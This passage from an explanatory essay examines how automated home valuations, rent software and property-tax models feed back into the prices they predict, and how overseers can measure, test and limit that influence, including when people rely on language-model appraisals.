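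Outsiders have since run their own experiment, using a browser extension that randomly rearranged its users' search results. *An engine not a camera* (2024), by Mendler-Dünner and two co-authors, analyses tens of thousands of those users' clicks. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that consistently ranking a site lower could cut its traffic from the top position by as much as 66%. They calculate that Google could influence about 30% of a shopping-comparison site's total traffic, under assumptions about how the site gets its visitors.

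A similar extension could show its users altered Zestimates and record which homes they save or visit. Researchers could learn little about sale prices from it, because few users would buy a home during the study, and each sale price also depends on a seller and rival bidders without the extension.

Regulators may find the measure attractive because it doesn't require a theory of the market. To measure RealPage's power over rents, they would need to know only how rents respond to a change in its recommendations, and wouldn't need a model of what competing landlords would have charged. But Hardt and colleagues point out that power is not the same as harm. For example, a website that moves prices closer to what homes are worth also has power. The researchers suggest using the measure to flag markets for closer investigation.

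The measure can also miss influence that firms share. In the paper's theoretical model, two firms that offer perfect substitutes each have zero power, because users leave a firm that treats them worse. Home buyers can compare Zillow with Redfin, but if both sites learned the same error from the same sale prices, comparing them only makes the error more convincing. An overseer who measured each firm alone would find little power in either.

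### Rolling out updates in a random order

Fu and colleagues had to infer Zillow's 2019 updates from changes in its charts. A company can make its own updates far more informative by running the old version alongside the new one for a few months without displaying the old estimates. This gives the exact gap between the two estimates for each home.

Releasing the new version region by region, in random order, would also separate feedback from drift. Suppose a new version raises estimates by 4% on average. Over the next three months, sale prices rise by 3.6% in regions that have it and by 3% in regions that don't. The 3% is drift, which affects both groups. The other 0.6 percentage points are the response to the estimates, so reliance is 0.6 ÷ 4, or 0.15. The drawback is that some regions keep the older model for a few more months.

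Choosing the order at random matters because statistical corrections are unreliable. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) compared estimates from non-random data with the results of an experiment on the same product. Simple comparisons were off by a meaningful margin. For one outcome, advanced methods removed all of the bias when applied carefully, but they could be as biased as the simple comparison when a preliminary step was skipped. A regulator who receives only the final number can't easily check whether the correction worked.

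### How drift changed fairness in Cook County

Cook County changed how it assesses homes for property tax in something close to a staggered rollout, though in a fixed order. The Assessor's Office replaced its old regressions and undocumented manual adjustments with richer data and a model built from decision trees. It applied the new system to Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Assessed values normally stay the same for the three years between reassessments, so any change in their accuracy during that time comes from the market.

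*Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) used this to study whether the new system was fairer. An assessment system is *regressive* if it values cheap homes at a higher share of their sale price than expensive ones, because owners of cheap homes then pay tax at a higher rate. Liu measured regressivity with the slope between a home's price and its ratio of assessed value to sale price. A slope of −0.43 means that a home selling for 10% more has a ratio about 4% lower. For each region, Liu compared the change in slope at reassessment with changes elsewhere in the county. The Chicago analysis covers 176,567 sales from 2018 to 2022.

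| Reassessment | Slope before | Change due to the new system | Average error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2021 | −0.43 | +0.22 | 40.0% → 28.0% |
| Northern suburbs, 2022 | about −0.22 | +0.03 to +0.05, not significant | 17.1% → 15.9% |
| Southern suburbs, 2023 | −0.39 | about 0 | 26.7% → 26.7% |

In Chicago, the new system removed about half of the regressivity. The assessment of a $200,000 home fell by about $39,000 relative to that of a $543,000 home. This would save the cheaper home's owner about $660 a year if the whole change came from lowering that home's assessment. In the north, the old values were already fairly accurate. The result in the south is more surprising, because its assessments in 2017 had been as regressive as Chicago's.

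Liu attributes much of the southern result to drift. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. Suppose a $100,000 home is assessed at $130,000 and a $300,000 home at $270,000. Their ratios of assessment to price are 1.30 and 0.90, which is strongly regressive. If the cheaper home's price doubles and the other's rises by a quarter, the ratios become 0.65 and 0.72, and the regressivity disappears without any change in the assessments. The effect was smaller in the southern suburbs, where the slope moved from −0.46 to −0.38 while the 2017 values were frozen.

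The boom then ended, and growth in the cheapest southern neighbourhoods slowed from 19% in 2022 to 4% in 2023. The new values reflected the level prices had reached, and turned out too high in the places that had been rising fastest. In Chicago the fast-rising neighbourhoods kept rising, so the same system left them undervalued. An auditor would have credited the model with a large gain in fairness after checking only Chicago, but would have called it useless after checking only the south.

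The data cover many sales but only three regions, so the statistical evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. Chicago's 2021 system also included a final adjustment designed to reduce regressivity. The office left that adjustment out of the 2024 reassessment, which still achieved about 70% of the improvement.

Assessments also have a small feedback effect on prices, which Liu's main analysis does not estimate. A higher assessment raises the tax bill, so a buyer should offer less. If a home is assessed $39,000 too high and the buyer expects to pay an extra $660 a year for three years, the offer should fall by about $1,800, the present value of the extra tax. Reliance is then about −0.05, and the lower sale price makes the measured error slightly larger than the true one. Assessed values were frozen between reassessments, so this feedback is unlikely to explain why fairness changed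 in those years.

Liu concludes that overseers should schedule audits according to market conditions rather than at fixed intervals, with a full audit whenever prices in cheap and expensive areas start to diverge. The ratios needed to detect this come from ordinary sales records. Liu has not tested whether such a trigger works better than a yearly audit. Assessors are also changing the models. The office's public code now offers a training option, studied in *Fair Property Tax* (2026), that is meant to reduce regressivity. If regressivity falls after the office adopts it, an overseer will again have to work out how much of the improvement came from the market.

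### Testing on sales the model did not influence

If a company hides its estimates for some randomly chosen homes, it gets a test set that its model influenced less. Suppose the model's estimates average 5% above sale prices for the hidden homes and 4.25% above for the rest. The ratio of the second figure to the first is 0.85, so reliance is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. If the model is right on average, both figures are zero and reliance can't be calculated from them.

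The model can also affect the sale prices of the hidden homes. If an earlier version of the model made nearby sale prices 1% too high, the hidden homes may sell for too much too, in which case the test will understate the true error.

Property-tax assessors have long known a cruder way to spoil the test, called *sales chasing*. Indiana's administrative code (*50 Ind. Admin. Code 27-2-11*) describes this as reappraising a home at or near its selling price because it has sold. Suppose a town has 100 identical homes worth $300,000, each assessed at $250,000. Ten are sold, and the assessor raises their assessments to $300,000. A study that compares assessments with sale prices now finds no error, although the other 90 homes are still assessed 17% too low. The ten new owners also pay 20% more tax than their neighbours.

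Comparing estimates with sale prices makes a model look more accurate than it is on other homes if the price has moved toward the estimate, as in a feedback loop, or the estimate has moved toward the price, as in sales chasing. The Indiana Administrative Code warns of the same distortion when assessors selectively revise the assessed values of homes based on their listing prices. Zillow's on-market figures closely fit that description, because they test estimates that the model has already revised using the list price.

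Cook County's 2021 system did something similar in extreme cases. If a home had sold in the previous three years and the model's prediction was below 0.7 times or above 2 times the sale price, the office moved the prediction to that limit. This would have improved the results of a test on those past sales. Liu's test largely avoids the problem because it uses sales from the years when the assessments were in force.

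The usual check for sales chasing is to compare how much values changed for sold and unsold homes. In the town above, assessments rose 20% for sold homes and not at all for the others. MAAO's *Selective Reappraisal (sales chasing) Testing* (2013), a guide for assessors, cautions that no single test proves sales chasing. *Detecting Biased Samples in Assessment* (Denne, 2017) reports that the IAAO's 2013 standard cites five methods. Indiana only requires assessors to consider using at least one. The IAAO published a draft revision, *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2026), in May.

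An overseer could apply the same check to a website by comparing how much its estimates change for newly listed homes and for similar homes that stay off the market. The check also applies to other AI systems. A developer who corrects a model's answers to known test questions but leaves the underlying fault in place raises the score without improving the model.

### Capping how much one model decides

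An overseer who can't measure the loop can still limit it. Suppose a model sets a share *s* of prices automatically, and everyone else relies on it with a weight of α. Overall reliance is then

s + (1 − s) × α

The table uses α = 0.15 and the earlier rule for how shared errors build up when home values drift by 3% between training rounds.

| Share of prices the model sets | Overall reliance | Typical true error |
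|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15 | 3.0% |
| 20% | 0.32 | 3.2% |
| 50% | 0.58 | 3.7% |
| 85% | 0.87 | 6.1% |
| 95% | 0.96 | 10.4% |

Capping the share of automated decisions at 50% would prevent most of the damage, and a stricter cap would prevent little more. This suggests that a cap matters for rent software that landlords leave on automatic, but hardly at all for an iBuyer with a 5% market share. The 50% of decisions returned to people would also take longer and introduce human errors.

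Two existing rules work like caps on reliance, although neither was written for that purpose. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac limit appraisal waivers by loan-to-value ratio, and RealPage's settlement lets each landlord set its own limits on automatic acceptance. Both help only if the people who take over use their own judgement. An appraiser who confirms whatever price the parties agreed, or a manager who accepts every recommendation by hand, does not reduce reliance. A cap on each company also does nothing about an error that several companies' models learned from the same data.

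*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) offers a way to decide where such limits are justified. It places each use of a model on a grid according to the strength of the model's influence and the seriousness of the consequences. Rent software that runs automatically would score high on both. A published estimate in a city with many sales would probably score lower on strength, so a log and an occasional experiment might be enough oversight.

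### Which lessons depend on housing

Housing is unusually well suited to studying feedback because the outcome is a dollar amount, is known within months, and in most US states can be looked up by anyone. Other deployed AI systems have only some of these advantages.

| Lesson from housing | Does it carry over to other AI systems? |
|---|---|
| Log each output with its time and model version | Yes, wherever people act on the output |
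| Good accuracy on recent data can hide influence | Yes, if outcomes move toward predictions; if people act to prevent the prediction, accuracy looks worse instead |
| Drift can change a test result when the model hasn't changed | Yes |
| Release updates in random order | Yes, if the groups don't affect each other; less so for a social network |
| Randomise some outputs | Easily for search results, rarely for loans or medical care |
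| Refused or failed cases are missing from the data | Yes; a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid |
| Independent errors cancel across comparable sales | Only where a system averages over many similar cases |
| Resale exposes an overpayment within months | Mostly specific to housing and other goods that firms resell |
| Outsiders can match predictions to public outcomes | Mostly specific to housing; elsewhere the company usually holds both |

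The last two rows matter most for oversight. A company that uses a model to screen job applicants has nothing like a home resale to reveal its mistakes, and outsiders have no record of how well the rejected applicants would have done.

### Language models that value homes

Anyone can now ask a chatbot what a home is worth. *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (Geerts, Reusens and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on 1,000 homes in each of King County, Flanders, Barcelona and Beijing. With ten similar homes in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini missed King County prices by 18.6% on average, compared with 13.8% for a conventional decision-tree model. With ten nearby homes and a market report in the prompt, the lowest language-model error in King County was 13.9%.

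The language models were much worse at estimating their own uncertainty. The researchers asked each one for a range that would contain the sale price 90% of the time. The decision-tree model's ranges came from a statistical method based on its past errors.

| Share of prices inside the "90%" range | King County | Flanders | Barcelona | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.5% | 25.8% | 40.3% | 1.2% |
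| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 57.5% | 51.4% | 64.0% | 3.6% |
| Decision-tree model | 90.5% | 90.5% | 86.2% | 85.1% |

These language models date from 2024 and are far weaker than those in use in late 2026, so current error rates may be quite different. But ranges that are too narrow matter for feedback, because people who believe them will rely too much on the estimate. If errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains 35.5% of prices would have to be about 3.6 times as wide to contain 90%. Suppose an owner's guess has a standard error of $20,000 and the chatbot's estimate has one of $30,000. The most accurate weighted average gives the chatbot a weight of 0.31, but if its range makes the error look 3.6 times smaller, the owner will give it a weight of 0.85.

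When the buyer and seller use the same model, they also get much the same error. Suppose the model typically misses by $20,000 and each side gives it half the weight in their own valuation. If they settle halfway between their valuations, the model's errors typically move the price by $10,000. If they used two such models with independent errors, the typical effect would be about $7,100. Errors in a widely used model such as the Zestimate could push many prices across a city in the same direction.

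A chatbot may also look up the Zestimate and repeat a figure close to it. The owner then mistakes one estimate for two. If she treats them as independent, each with a standard error of $30,000, the combined weight she gives them rises from 0.31 to 0.47. In that case, competition between websites and chatbots would not reduce reliance on the shared figure.

Overseers would find this loop harder to observe than Zillow's. Everyone who opens a home's page sees the same Zestimate, and researchers can copy it. A chatbot's answers are private and may change with the wording of the question. An outsider could ask each major chatbot to value the same few thousand homes every month, which would reveal errors the models share and jumps in their estimates after an update. It would not show how many buyers and sellers had asked a chatbot for a valuation, or what they did with the answer.

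The companies that run chatbots could learn more, because a chatbot's answers vary by chance. It might value two nearly identical homes at $410,000 and $425,000. With the logging that *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* proposes, an analyst could match the conversations to later listings and check whether the owner who got the higher answer listed at a higher price. The analyst would need the owners' consent to link their conversations to an address, and would have to use each owner's first answer, since people who dislike an answer may ask again until they get one they prefer.
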